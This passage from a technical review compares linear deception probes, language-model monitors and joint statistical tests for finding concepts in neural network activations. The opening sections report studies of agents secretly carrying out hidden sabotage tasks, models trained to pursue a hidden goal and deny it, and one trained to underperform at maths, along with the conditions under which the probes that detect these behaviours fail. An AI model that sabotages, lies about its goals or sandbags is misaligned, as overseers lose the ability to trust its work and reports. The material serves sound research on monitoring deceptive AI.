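The dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that contradicts something earlier in the transcript. Most of the transcripts consist of a conversation with an honest or deceptive answer, followed by an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No".

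Only one of the four types of probe is linear. It fits a logistic regression at each of six layers, reads a single token, and averages the six outputs. The second type replaces each regression with a small neural network. The other two, called EFC and axial, combine activations nonlinearly across many tokens and layers.

The main test was SHADE-Arena, in which agents carry out an ordinary task and, in half the runs, also follow instructions to complete a hidden one. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran nine open models on 14 scenarios, with 700 runs per model. After each step they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, filled in each of the two possible answers, and took the difference between the probe's scores for them. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitor, which read the agent's actions as text. In BashArena,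 a similar test with 628 tasks, the probe scored 0.980 and the monitor 0.976, and the probe cost a small fraction as much to run.

The BashArena result comes from the EFC probe, so it is not evidence for a single direction. The linear probe's record is mixed. On most of the larger models, its AUROC in SHADE-Arena was within 0.05 of the other probes' scores. But on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, it scored 0.89, while EFC and axial scored 0.98. With the cutoff set to allow false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, the linear probe caught 16% of the steps after sabotage began, compared with 65% for EFC. On Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught more than EFC, 46% compared with 29%.

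It's hard to say how much of the gap on Kimi K3 is due to linearity, since the linear probe also reads only one token. The small neural network reads the same token and scored 0.94, which suggests that nonlinearity accounts for about half of the gap. The linear probe may also have been undertrained, since its loss was still falling at the highest learning rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried.

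They also tested lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. In one test, Chinese models gave true or false answers to politically sensitive questions. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, which is the study's best evidence for simple linear probes. Another test used eight versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another. Axial probes had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform at maths. The 0.63 rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may not have believed it had the goal without one.

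A much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying the lie, did about as well on these eight models. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. All the probes were far worse on small models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the linear probe on Qwen3.5-2B caught less than 5% of the steps after sabotage began.

### When the test data change

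In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) looked for conditions that make linear probes fail. The study covers four Gemma 3 models (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and three datasets of 2,000 examples each. One dataset contains factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, another contains role-play scenarios, and the third contains answers that contradict the model's apparent beliefs.

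When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. A perfect fit to the training data was guaranteed, because the 27-billion-parameter model has 5,376 activations per layer and Kumar used 1,200 training examples. The held-out scores show that the probes had also learned patterns that hold beyond those examples. But they often failed on the other datasets, as these AUROCs for the largest model show.

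| Training data | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role play | Tested on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 is far worse than chance. Reversing the scores would give 0.85, so the probe trained on factual questions contained information about the belief dataset, but with the wrong sign.

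Kumar checked whether the probes failed because each dataset had a different best layer. Retraining at the other dataset's best layer did not help on average, so Kumar concluded that this was not the cause. This check calls for some caution because its baseline was meant to reproduce the scores above, but averages 0.60 for the largest model, while the six scores across datasets average 0.42.

Changes in style also caused failures. When the largest model answered as a pirate, a poet or in one of six other styles, the AUROC of the probe trained on factual questions fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.49. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four, where its AUROC averaged 0.983. Kumar concludes that the original failure was entirely due to narrow training data.

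This probably overstates the effect of the added styles. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, where a probe trained without any extra styles had averaged only 0.485 on the four test styles. At layer 34, the same kind of probe already averaged 0.921. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer. Adding styles and changing layers are both useful, but a researcher who chose a layer by its score on ordinary held-out data would not have known that layer 27 was fragile.

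Kumar also argues that deception does not lie along one direction, because a probe using one dimension had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five dimensions gave over 0.90. But that one dimension was the direction along which activations varied most, which may have little to do with deception. The full logistic regression also produces just one direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998. The failures across datasets are better evidence, but only against a single direction for all kinds of deception, since each kind could still have its own.

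These probes may also be detecting the instruction to lie rather than deception itself. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly. The probes scored these answers as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

A probe can fail on new combinations of concepts even when every concept appeared in its training data. Suppose three concepts each have their own neuron, and each training example contains either concepts 1 and 2, with activations (1, 1, 0), or concepts 2 and 3, with activations (0, 1, 1). A difference-of-means probe for concept 1 has weights (1, 0, −1), so the two kinds of example score 1 and −1. An example with concepts 1 and 3 has activations (1, 0, 1) and scores 0, exactly at the cutoff. Concept 1 was present in training only when concept 3 was absent,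 so the probe has a negative weight on concept 3's neuron, which cancels the positive weight on concept 1's neuron.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that superposition makes this problem worse. If the direction for concept 3 lies halfway between those for concepts 1 and 2, the same activations could mean concept 3 alone or a mixture of the other two. A linear probe for concept 1 gives a partial reading in either case. Unlike any fixed set of weights, sparse coding can search for the explanation of each input that has the least total activity, which here is concept 3 alone.

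Researchers compared sparse coding with a linear probe on artificial data, training on some combinations of concepts and testing on others. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. When given the true directions, sparse coding reached about 0.97. With many more concepts, it could no longer learn the right directions from the data and did worse than the linear probe.

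By one estimate, if a million concepts exist and 100 are active at once, a model needs about 920 dimensions for a nonlinear method to recover the concepts and about 20,000 for a linear one. A typical model has about 4,096. These figures are rough because they come from formulas that give only rates of growth, with the unknown constants set to 1. They also apply to recovering all the concepts, whereas a detection probe needs to recover only one.

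Nobody has yet shown this failure in a real language model under controlled conditions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. On eight ordinary classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%, which gives little reason to abandon probes. Researchers who know which concepts might become entangled can also include every combination in the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this by pairing each kind of first answer, honest or deceptive, with both honest and deceptive replies to the follow-up question.

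### Concepts that no line separates

More training data cannot help a single-direction probe if no direction separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. The standard example is exclusive-or, in which a concept is present when exactly one of two neurons is active.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Concept | Reading with weights w₁ and w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Absent | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Present | w₁ |
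| 0 | 1 | Present | w₂ |
| 1 | 1 | Absent | w₁ + w₂ |

If the four cases are equally common, the average reading is (w₁ + w₂)/2 both with and without the concept. The difference of means is therefore zero for every choice of weights, and the AUROC is always 0.5. The Fisher direction and logistic regression do no better, since both give each neuron a weight of zero. Yet the two neurons together determine the concept. Adding their product as a third input lets a linear probe detect it perfectly, because a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

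Researchers can check for concepts like this by training a small neural network on the same activations and seeing whether it does much better than a linear probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets up this comparison for medical questions, using a network with 128 hidden units. In Kumar's tests on factual questions, a neural network changed the AUROC by no more than 0.001, though the linear probes left almost no room for improvement. On a harder dataset, Hollinsworth and colleagues' neural network averaged 0.956 per layer on held-out transcripts, compared with 0.925 for the linear probe.

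So a single direction captures most, but not all, of what these classifiers could find about deception. The rest is hard to search for directly, because 1,000 neurons have 499,500 pairwise products, and a concept could depend on three or more neurons at once.

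## Testing many features together

A joint test can detect whether a layer carries information about a concept without identifying a particular neuron or direction. It pools the evidence from every unit without fitting any weights, so it can use all the labelled examples instead of holding half of them back.

### The joint null hypothesis

The joint null hypothesis is that no unit in the set differs between the two classes. If δⱼ is the true effect size of unit j, and there are p units, the version for averages is

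H₀: δ₁ = δ₂ = … = δₚ = 0.

Rejecting the joint null hypothesis means that at least one unit differs, but doesn't identify which. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) point out in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that this has been true of joint tests since the 1920s, when Ronald Fisher introduced the analysis of variance to test whether any of several treatments has an effect.

A broader null hypothesis is that the whole pattern of activations has the same distribution in both classes. The exclusive-or concept violates only this broader hypothesis, because its two neurons differ between the classes only in combination. A test built from separate scores for each neuron cannot detect that difference, however it combines the scores.

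Most joint tests start from z-scores. A unit's z-score is the difference between its two class averages divided by the standard error of that difference. If the unit is unrelated to the concept, its z-score averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. With n examples per class, a unit with effect size δ has an average z-score of δ√(n/2), or about 7.1δ when n is 100.

### Sums, squares and the maximum

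The simplest joint test adds the z-scores. Statisticians call it Stouffer's method, after the sociologist Samuel Stouffer:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₚ) / √p.

If the units are independent and H₀ is true, Z is itself a z-score, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 0.05 level. Small effects in the same direction add up, but effects in opposite directions cancel.

Squaring the z-scores before adding them removes the cancellation:

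Q = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₚ².

If H₀ holds and the units are independent, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with mean p and standard deviation √(2p). Arias-Castro and colleagues note that analysis of variance reduces to this test when the noise variance is known and equal.

The maximum test uses only the largest z-score. Comparing that score with a cutoff adjusted for p tests is the same as testing each unit with a Bonferroni correction. Single-unit testing is therefore also a joint test, and a significant result identifies a unit.

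The table gives the power of each test at the 0.05 level in two cases, both with 1,000 independent units and 100 examples per class. In the first, 100 of the units have an effect size of 0.15, so their z-scores average 1.06. In the second, a single unit has an effect size of 0.8, so its z-score averages 5.66. For Bonferroni, power is the probability of finding at least one unit with a real effect.

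| Test | 100 units at 0.15, same direction | 100 units at 0.15, half in each direction | One unit at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided Bonferroni | 21% | 11% | 96% |
| Summed z-scores | 96% | 5% | 7% |
| Sum of squares | 78% | 78% | 18% |

With the Bonferroni correction, a unit must exceed a z-score of 3.89 to be detected. Each weak unit does so with probability 0.0023, so the chance that at least one of the hundred does is 21%. The joint test sums the z-scores of all 1,000 units and divides by √1,000 to get Z. The hundred weak units together shift Z by 100 × 1.06/√1,000, or 3.35, which is far above the cutoff of 1.645. The single strong unit shifts Z by only 5.66/√1,000, or 0.18.

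Whether it is better to add up the evidence or look for the best unit depends on how concentrated the concept is. A researcher who doesn't know this can run summed z-scores and Bonferroni together, each at the 0.025 level. The combination detects the hundred weak units about 92% of the time and the strong one about 95% of the time, in each case only a few percentage points less often than the better test alone.

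The choice between the sum and the sum of squares depends on the size of the z-scores as well as their signs. If m of the p units have an average z-score of δ_z, all in the same direction, they shift the sum by mδ_z/√p and the sum of squares by mδ_z²/√(2p), measured in each statistic's standard deviation under H₀. The sum of squares therefore has the advantage when these units' z-scores average more than about √2, which corresponds to an effect size of 0.2 with 100 examples per class.

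Joint tests also compare well with probes on this example. A difference-of-means probe trained on 50 examples per class and tested on the other 50 would detect the hundred weak units only about 53% of the time, compared with 78% for the sum of squares. Neither method needs to know the signs beforehand. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (Kia, 2016) cites other researchers' related warning that classification accuracy needs extra caution as a test statistic when examples are few, dimensions are many and the signal is weak. The probe has the advantage that it can classify new inputs afterwards.

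These results depend on choosing a sensible set of units to test. Adding 9,000 irrelevant units to the original 1,000 cuts the summed z-score test's power to detect the weak units from 96% to 28%. The Bonferroni test's power to detect the strong unit falls only from 96% to 89%.

### Higher criticism

Sometimes the units that carry a concept are too few to noticeably shift a sum over all units and too weak to stand out individually. Higher criticism is a test for this case. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace it to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. In the story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

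Tukey proposed testing the number of significant results:

HC₀.₀₅ = √p × (fraction significant at 0.05 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95).

The statistic is about −0.4 for the psychologist. For the hundred weak units, we would expect about 73 of the 1,000 one-sided tests to be significant instead of 50, which gives 3.3. Tukey suggested treating a value of 2 or more as significant.

A fixed level of 0.05 is a poor choice for the single strong unit, which raises the expected count from 50 to just 51. Donoho and Jin therefore compute the statistic at every level up to some limit α₀ and keep the largest value. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, this is

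HC* = max over i ≤ α₀p of √p × (i/p − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

The strong unit typically has a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻⁹, which by itself makes HC* about 360.

They proved that, as the number of units grows, HC* succeeds wherever any test could, without being told how many real units there are or how strong they are. Their model assumes independent units, a fraction p^(−β) of which have an average z-score of √(2r log p), with β between 1/2 and 1. Detection is possible if r exceeds

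- β − 1/2, when β is at most 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is larger.

For all β between 1/2 and 1, the maximum test needs the signal strength r to exceed (1 − √(1 − β))². It is therefore as good as higher criticism for the rarest signals, where β is at least 3/4, and worse when β is below 3/4.

The proof also shows that when r is below 1/4, the best place to count is at twice the real units' average z-score. If that average is 1.5, for example, the excess is clearest at 3. Few real units score that high, but unrelated units become rare even faster as the z-score rises.

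Arias-Castro and colleagues extended these results to regression with many predictors, provided that most pairs of predictors are nearly uncorrelated. They assume that p^(1−α) of the p effects are real, so a larger α means sparser effects. The sum of squares is essentially optimal when α is at most 1/2, the maximum is optimal when α is at least 3/4, and higher criticism is optimal for every α above 1/2. These values of α, 1/2 and 3/4, correspond to about 32 and 6 real units out of 1,000, or about 126 and 11 of the 16,000 latents in a typical sparse autoencoder.

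These boundaries hold in the limit of very many units, and they are optimistic for real searches. With 16,000 latents, 48 of which carry a real signal, the theory puts the weakest detectable average z-score at about 1.39. The best threshold for counting latents would then be 2.78. Chance alone would put about 43 latents above it, with a standard deviation of 6.6, and the latents with a real signal would add about four, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

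The theoretical cutoff for HC* is also too low in practice. For 1,000 units it is √(2 log log 1,000), or about 1.97, but the smallest p-value alone pushes HC* above that in about 16% of cases where H₀ is true. A valid cutoff at the 0.05 level must be at least 4.2, so searching every level probably loses a good deal of power on the hundred weak units. Ignoring p-values below 1/p lowers the cutoff but discards the single strong unit. Shuffling the labels, as with a probe, is the safest way to set the cutoff. Berk-Jones statistics and scan statistics, which the next section covers, are other ways to search for a group of unknown size.

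### Hotelling's test and the choice of coordinates

The tests so far give each unit a separate score. Hotelling's T-squared, which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1931, also uses the covariance between units. With n examples per class,

T² = (n/2) × d′S⁻¹d,

where d is the list of differences between the class averages, d′ is the same list written as a row, and S is the covariance matrix estimated within the classes.

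The Fisher direction is the weighted combination of units with the largest squared t-statistic, and T² is the value of that square. A t-statistic is a z-score with an estimated standard deviation. The distribution of T² under H₀ already accounts for the search over all combinations, so we can validly use Hotelling's test to assess the best direction on the same examples that determined it, provided that the activations are roughly bell-shaped and there are enough examples.

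A further property matters for neural networks. Suppose we replace every list of activations a with Ma, where M is any invertible matrix. The differences become Md and the covariance becomes MSM′, so

(Md)′(MSM′)⁻¹(Md) = d′M′(M′)⁻¹S⁻¹M⁻¹Md = d′S⁻¹d.

T² is the same whether we measure the original neurons, a rotated version of them, or mixtures of them on different scales.

The maximum test depends heavily on the choice of coordinates. If a single unit out of 1,000 has an effect size of 0.8, rotating the space can spread the effect equally over all the new coordinates, giving each an effect size of 0.025 with the same sign. The power of the maximum test with Bonferroni correction then falls from 96% to about 10%, while that of summed z-scores rises from 7% to nearly 100%. The power of the sum-of-squares test stays at 18%, because rotation preserves the sum of squares when the noise is independent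 and equally large in every unit.

Rotating the activations doesn't change the information they carry about a concept, so whether the concept is found to be concentrated or diffuse depends partly on the coordinates. The axes of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary, which is a reason to prefer a test that doesn't depend on them. Such a test gives up useful information in a feed-forward block or a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, where the axes are more likely to be meaningful. Hotelling's test can also give different results on an autoencoder's latents than on the underlying activations, because an encoder that sets negative values to zero is not an invertible linear change of coordinates.

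### When there are more units than examples

Hotelling's test breaks down when units outnumber examples, because S then has no inverse. With 200 examples in two classes and 1,000 units, there are at least 802 independent directions along which the examples within each class do not vary. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), classical methods that invert a matrix become unstable or ill-posed when there are many features.

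Hotelling's test loses power well before that point. Suppose the effect size along the best direction is 1, there are 100 examples per class, and we add irrelevant units to the set. With 10 units in total, the test almost always detects the concept. With 150, its power is about 32%, and with 190 it is about 10%. If we knew the true covariance instead of estimating it, the power with 190 units would still be about 76%.

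The usual fix for an unstable S is shrinkage, which replaces S with a more stable matrix, such as the S + cI also used to stabilize the Fisher direction. A more drastic version keeps only the diagonal of S, which turns T² into a sum of squared t-statistics. Each version loses part of the invariance of T². Using S + cI gives the same result after a rotation but not after rescaling individual units, while the diagonal version gives the same result after rescaling but not after a rotation.

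The alternative is projection, which reduces the activations to a smaller number of combinations before applying Hotelling's test. Random combinations are easy to justify, but reducing the 1,000 units in the example to 50 of them keeps only about 5% of the squared effect, and the power to detect the concept in the hundred weak units falls to about 12%. Principal components, the combinations along which activations vary most, work better if they capture the concept, but they miss it if it lies along a direction in which activations vary little.

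Hotelling's original cutoffs no longer apply after shrinkage, so the p-value should come from shuffled labels, as with a probe. The principal components do not depend on the labels, so a researcher can compute them once. If the researcher chose c using the detection score, however, that choice must be repeated in every shuffle.

### Differences beyond the average

Energy distance compares whole distributions instead of averages. If X and X* are random examples with the concept, and Y and Y* are random examples without it, the energy distance is

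2E|X − Y| − E|X − X*| − E|Y − Y*|,

where E is an average over random draws and the bars mean ordinary distance. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the exclusive-or example, the concept is present at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and absent at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every point in one class is at distance 1 from every point in the other. Two random draws from the same class are equally likely to be 0 or √2 apart, so their average distance is √2/2. The energy distance is therefore 2 − √2/2 − √2/2, or about 0.59, even though the class averages are the same.

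A kernel test works in the same way but uses a measure of similarity, called a kernel, in place of distance:

E k(X, X*) + E k(Y, Y*) − 2E k(X, Y).

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. If k multiplies matching activations and adds the products, the test measures the squared distance between the class averages, which is again a sum of squares. If k also adds 1 to the sum of products and squares the total, the test includes the products of all pairs of units without computing each one. A kernel that falls off smoothly with distance can in principle detect any difference between two distributions.

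This generality helps much less in high dimensions. If we add 1,000 irrelevant neurons with a standard deviation of 1 to the exclusive-or pair, typical distances between examples grow to about 45 and the energy distance falls from 0.59 to about 0.000003. The difference still exists, but no realistic number of examples would reveal it. Tests for differences beyond averages work best on small sets of neurons, or on sets already reduced to a few dimensions.

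In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) use an energy test to compare two language models' representations of the same inputs, not to detect a concept. They draw repeated subsamples from each set of representations and summarise the clusters in each subsample as a curve. The test statistic is the energy distance between the two groups of curves, and they compute the p-value by shuffling which group each curve belongs to. They applied the test to a small Llama model as they trained it more and more aggressively to treat a list of different words as having one definition, and they report that the test tracked the damage to the model.

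Reducing each subsample to a curve avoids the problem of high dimensions, but the subsamples all come from the same few hundred word uses. Drawing more subsamples makes the p-value smaller without adding new words, so a significant result may not extend to words outside the list.

### Burden tests and SKAT in genetics

Geneticists have faced the choice between sums and squares for years, because rare genetic variants pose a similar problem to weak units. A variant that appears in fewer than 1% to 5% of chromosomes is too rare to show a clear effect on its own unless the study or the effect is very large. Geneticists therefore usually test all the variants in a gene or region together.

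Burden tests, which correspond to summed z-scores, add up the rare variants each person carries and test whether the total is related to a disease. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Rare Variant Association Testing for Sequencing Data*, object that these tests assume every variant acts in the same direction and with the same strength, apart from known weights. In a real region, most variants probably do nothing, some increase the risk and some reduce it.

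Their alternative, the sequence kernel association test (SKAT), treats the variants' effects as random draws with mean zero and variance wⱼτ, where wⱼ is a weight for variant j. The joint null hypothesis then reduces to a single equation, τ = 0. A test of this kind is a variance-component test. Its statistic is

Q = w₁S₁² + w₂S₂² + … + wₚSₚ²,

where Sⱼ measures the association between variant j and the part of the outcome that other variables, such as age and ancestry, do not explain. A burden test squares the weighted sum of the same scores, instead of adding their squares.

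The weights can be anything that does not depend on the outcome, because weights that use the outcome change the distribution of Q under the null hypothesis. Wu and colleagues give more weight to rarer variants by default. A bad choice of such weights reduces the test's power but doesn't cause false alarms.

Lee, Wu and Lin (2012), in *Optimal tests for rare variant effects in sequencing association studies*, combined the two approaches. Their statistic is

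Q_ρ = (1 − ρ) × Q_SKAT + ρ × Q_burden.

The method computes a p-value for several values of ρ from 0 to 1, takes the smallest, and corrects for having chosen it. If a fraction f of the variants matter and a fraction g of those act in the positive direction, the best ρ is approximately f²(2g − 1)².

For the hundred weak units out of 1,000, this gives a ρ of 0.01. The hundred units raise (z₁ + … + zₚ)² by about 11,250 and the sum of squares by only about 112, so a 1% weight on the squared sum makes the two contributions about equal.

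In simulations, SKAT was more powerful than burden tests when 10% of the rare variants affected the trait, and burden tests were more powerful when 50% did and all acted in the same direction. Burden tests lost much of their power when a fifth of the variants affecting the trait acted in the opposite direction. The combined test's power was close to that of the better method or higher than both. It produced slightly too many false positives at the very strict cutoffs used in genome-wide studies.

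Lee and colleagues made each effect three times as strong in the 10% simulations as in the 50% ones, to compensate for the smaller number of effects. By the rule of thumb above, stronger individual effects favour squares whatever their number, so these simulations don't show that squares suit sparse effects and sums suit dense ones. In the earlier table, the sum wins even though only 10% of the units carry the concept, because each effect is so weak.

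### Goeman's global test

Gene expression studies use a similar method, which Jelle Goeman and colleagues introduced in 2004 as the global test. It turns prediction into a hypothesis test. As *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* explains, if a set of genes is related to a disease, their activity should help predict who has it. The test uses the regression model

E(Yᵢ) = h⁻¹(α + β₁xᵢ₁ + … + βₘxᵢₘ),

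where Yᵢ is the outcome for patient i, xᵢⱼ is the activity of gene j in that patient, and h is a link function, such as the one in logistic regression. The null hypothesis is that every β is zero.

The global test uses the same model as a linear probe, but its inputs are gene activity instead of neural network activations. Like SKAT, it treats the coefficients as random and tests whether their variance is zero, rather than estimating each one, so it still works when there are more genes than patients.

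Testing features in sets also reduces the correction for multiple tests. *Combined LC-MS/MS feature grouping, statistical prioritization, and interactive networking in msFeaST* applies the global test to groups of chemically related molecules, so it corrects for the number of groups times the number of comparisons rather than the number of molecules. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* says that group results can be more reproducible between studies than results for individual variables. Most such analyses use groups drawn from earlier biological knowledge.

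### Voxels and patterns in brain imaging

Brain imaging researchers have had a similar debate about where information is. A scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. In *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience*, Bzdok (2016) describes how researchers long fitted a separate model to each voxel and then spent two decades refining the correction for multiple tests. Kia notes that this approach gives clear maps but loses sensitivity after correction.

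Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) proposed the best-known alternative in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. Earlier studies had found areas that respond most strongly to faces or to places, which suggested that each area was specialised for one category. Haxby and colleagues suspected that weaker responses elsewhere also carried information. To test this, they scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images.

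They split each person's data into two halves and computed the average pattern of responses to each category in each half. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the pattern for chairs in one half was more similar to the pattern for chairs in the other half than to the pattern for shoes. 96% of comparisons were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Then they removed the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. Accuracy fell only to 94%, so the information was not confined to the strongest responses. Accuracy was 93% using only the region that responded most strongly to houses, and 83% using only the much smaller region that responded most strongly to faces.

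Researchers can easily run the same check on a neural network by removing the highest-scoring units and repeating the joint test on the rest. If the test no longer detects the concept, the concept was concentrated in the removed units. Otherwise, the remaining units carry at least some of the same information. Researchers who use the labels to choose which units to remove should do so on separate examples.

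Distributed patterns are weaker evidence about how a system is organised. In *What Evidence Supports Special Processing for Faces?*, Cowell and Cottrell trained an artificial network on six categories of images from an earlier brain study and applied pattern analysis to one of its layers. The results were consistent with both Haxby's study and another that contradicted it. If one network can produce both sets of results, the patterns alone can't show which account is right.

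### What carries over to neural networks

SAE latents closely resemble rare variants. In the 16,000-latent Gemma 2 dictionary, the average latent fires on about 0.4% of tokens, so in a sample of 100 tokens per class it would typically fire once or not at all. Its z-score is far from normally distributed, so the cutoffs should come from shuffled labels. Such infrequent firing is also a strong reason to pool latents.

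Whether the effects share a direction depends on the type of unit. A neuron's activation can rise or fall when a concept is present, which favours sums of squares. The fragments of a split concept should all fire more often when the concept is present, which favours summed z-scores, but only in a well-chosen set. In the earlier example of a concept split eleven ways, the fragments have z-scores of about 3. They shift the summed z-score by 0.26 among 16,000 latents, which is too small to detect, and by 4.7 in a group of 50 latents with similar decoder directions.

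SKAT's method of adjusting for other variables is also useful for testing activations. If sentences about animals are shorter than the others, a researcher can first predict the labels from sentence length, then test whether the activations explain the remaining variation in the labels.

Neural networks lack the ready-made sets that genetics and brain imaging can use for joint tests. Genes have boundaries that biologists established for other reasons, and neighbouring voxels are physically close, but the neurons in a layer have no meaningful order. There is therefore no direct equivalent of a "searchlight", which moves a pattern test through small neighbourhoods of the brain. Layers and attention heads are natural sets, but they are large. Smaller groups have to be based on something like similar decoder directions, and they may not match the concept.

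Sample size limits research on models less than it limits genetics, because running ten times as many sentences through a model is often easier than recruiting ten times as many patients. With 1,000 examples per class instead of 100, Bonferroni-corrected tests would detect at least one of the hundred weak units almost every time. Joint tests therefore help most when labels are hard to get or examples are rare, as with real cases of deception. Adding sentences helps less if they are near-copies of each other. Correlated units also make the cutoffs for independent units wrong, which a later section discusses.

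### From a significant set to its members

The most common objection to joint tests is that they show that a group of units carries information about a concept, but not which units carry it. A p-value for 1,000 units, for example, does not identify a neuron to switch off or a latent to examine.

After finding a significant set, a natural next step is to look at the individual scores within it. *Globaltest and GOEAST* does this for groups of genes, counting a gene as a significant contributor if its z-score is above 2. This is reasonable for suggesting candidates, but in a large set some irrelevant genes will pass that cutoff by chance.

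Closed testing, which Ruth Marcus, Eric Peritz and K. Ruben Gabriel introduced in 1976, keeps the probability of making any false claim to at most 5%, however many subsets we examine. It declares a subset significant only if the joint test rejects that subset and every larger subset that contains it, each at the 0.05 level. Suppose T is the set of all units unrelated to the concept. Any false claim is about a subset of T, so it requires the test to reject T itself, which happens at most 5% of the time.

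Closed testing can also give a lower limit on the number of real units in a set, even if the researcher picked the set after seeing the results. But 1,000 units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so closed testing is practical only for tests with a shortcut that avoids checking every subset. For the maximum test, the shortcut is a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni.

A method that takes less computation arranges the units in a tree before looking at the labels, with the whole set at the top and each set split into two smaller ones. We test the whole set at the 0.05 level, and test the two parts of a set only if the test on that set succeeds. Each set's cutoff is 0.05 times its share of the units, so a set with half the units has a cutoff of 0.025. The first false claim on any path down the tree must come from the largest unrelated set on that path. These largest sets do not overlap, so their cutoffs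 add up to at most 0.05, which limits the chance of making any false claim to 0.05.

We can search further down the tree when it groups the weak units together. If the hundred weak units are spread evenly over the branches, summed z-scores detect the concept in any given half of the tree about 66% of the time, in a quarter 29% and in an eighth 9%. In that case the search usually stops after one or two splits, and we learn little more than that the concept is widespread.

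If the tree happens to place all hundred in the same group of 125, that group has an average summed z-score of 9.5 and is almost certain to be detected. The search can usually continue down to groups of about 31 units, 25 of which carry the concept. Smaller groups contain too little combined evidence. No follow-up procedure can reliably identify an individual unit with an effect size of 0.15 from 100 examples per class, because the evidence for each unit is barely larger than the noise.

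## Searching for the group of neurons that responds

The joint tests in the previous section require a researcher to choose a set of neurons first. Subset scanning chooses the set as part of the test, by searching for the group of neurons and the group of inputs whose activations together look least like normal activity. It needs ordinary inputs for comparison, but no labelled examples of the concept. Epidemiologists use the same kind of search to find clusters of counties with unusually many cases of a disease.

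### Turning activations into p-values

Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-Based Subset Scanning*, describe the procedure step by step for image generators. They first run background inputs through the network and record every neuron's activation. They then run new inputs through it and compare each activation with the same neuron's background activations. With B background inputs, the empirical p-value is

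p = (1 + number of background activations at least as large) / (1 + B).

If 19 of 999 background inputs activate the neuron at least as strongly as the new input does, p is 0.02. The added 1 keeps p above zero even when no background input activates the neuron as strongly as the new one.

When a new input comes from the same population as the background, its p-value for any neuron is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is true whether the neuron's activations follow a bell curve or are heavily skewed, so p-values put very different neurons on a common scale. The formula above detects only unusually high activations. Counting the background activations that are at least as small detects unusually low ones, and a two-tailed version detects both.

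### The Berk-Jones score

The next step is to score a set by its excess of small p-values. Suppose a set contains N p-values, and N_α of them are below a threshold α. Chance alone would put about αN there. The Berk-Jones score is

N × KL(N_α/N, α), where KL(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the observed share x equals the expected share y and grows as they move apart. The score counts only an excess of x over y, so it is zero if x is below y. Higher criticism can replace Berk-Jones in the same search.

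For one input, 15 of a layer's 100 neurons might have p-values below 0.05. The whole layer then scores 100 × KL(0.15, 0.05), or about 7.0. The 15 neurons alone score 15 × log(20), or about 44.9, because leaving out the other 85 raises the share of neurons with p-values below 0.05 from 15% to 100%.

Like higher criticism, the scan tries several values of α and keeps the highest score.

### Sorting instead of searching

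With many inputs, the p-values form a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The scan starts with a random selection of inputs and finds the best neurons for them. It then finds the best inputs for those neurons, and alternates until the score stops rising.

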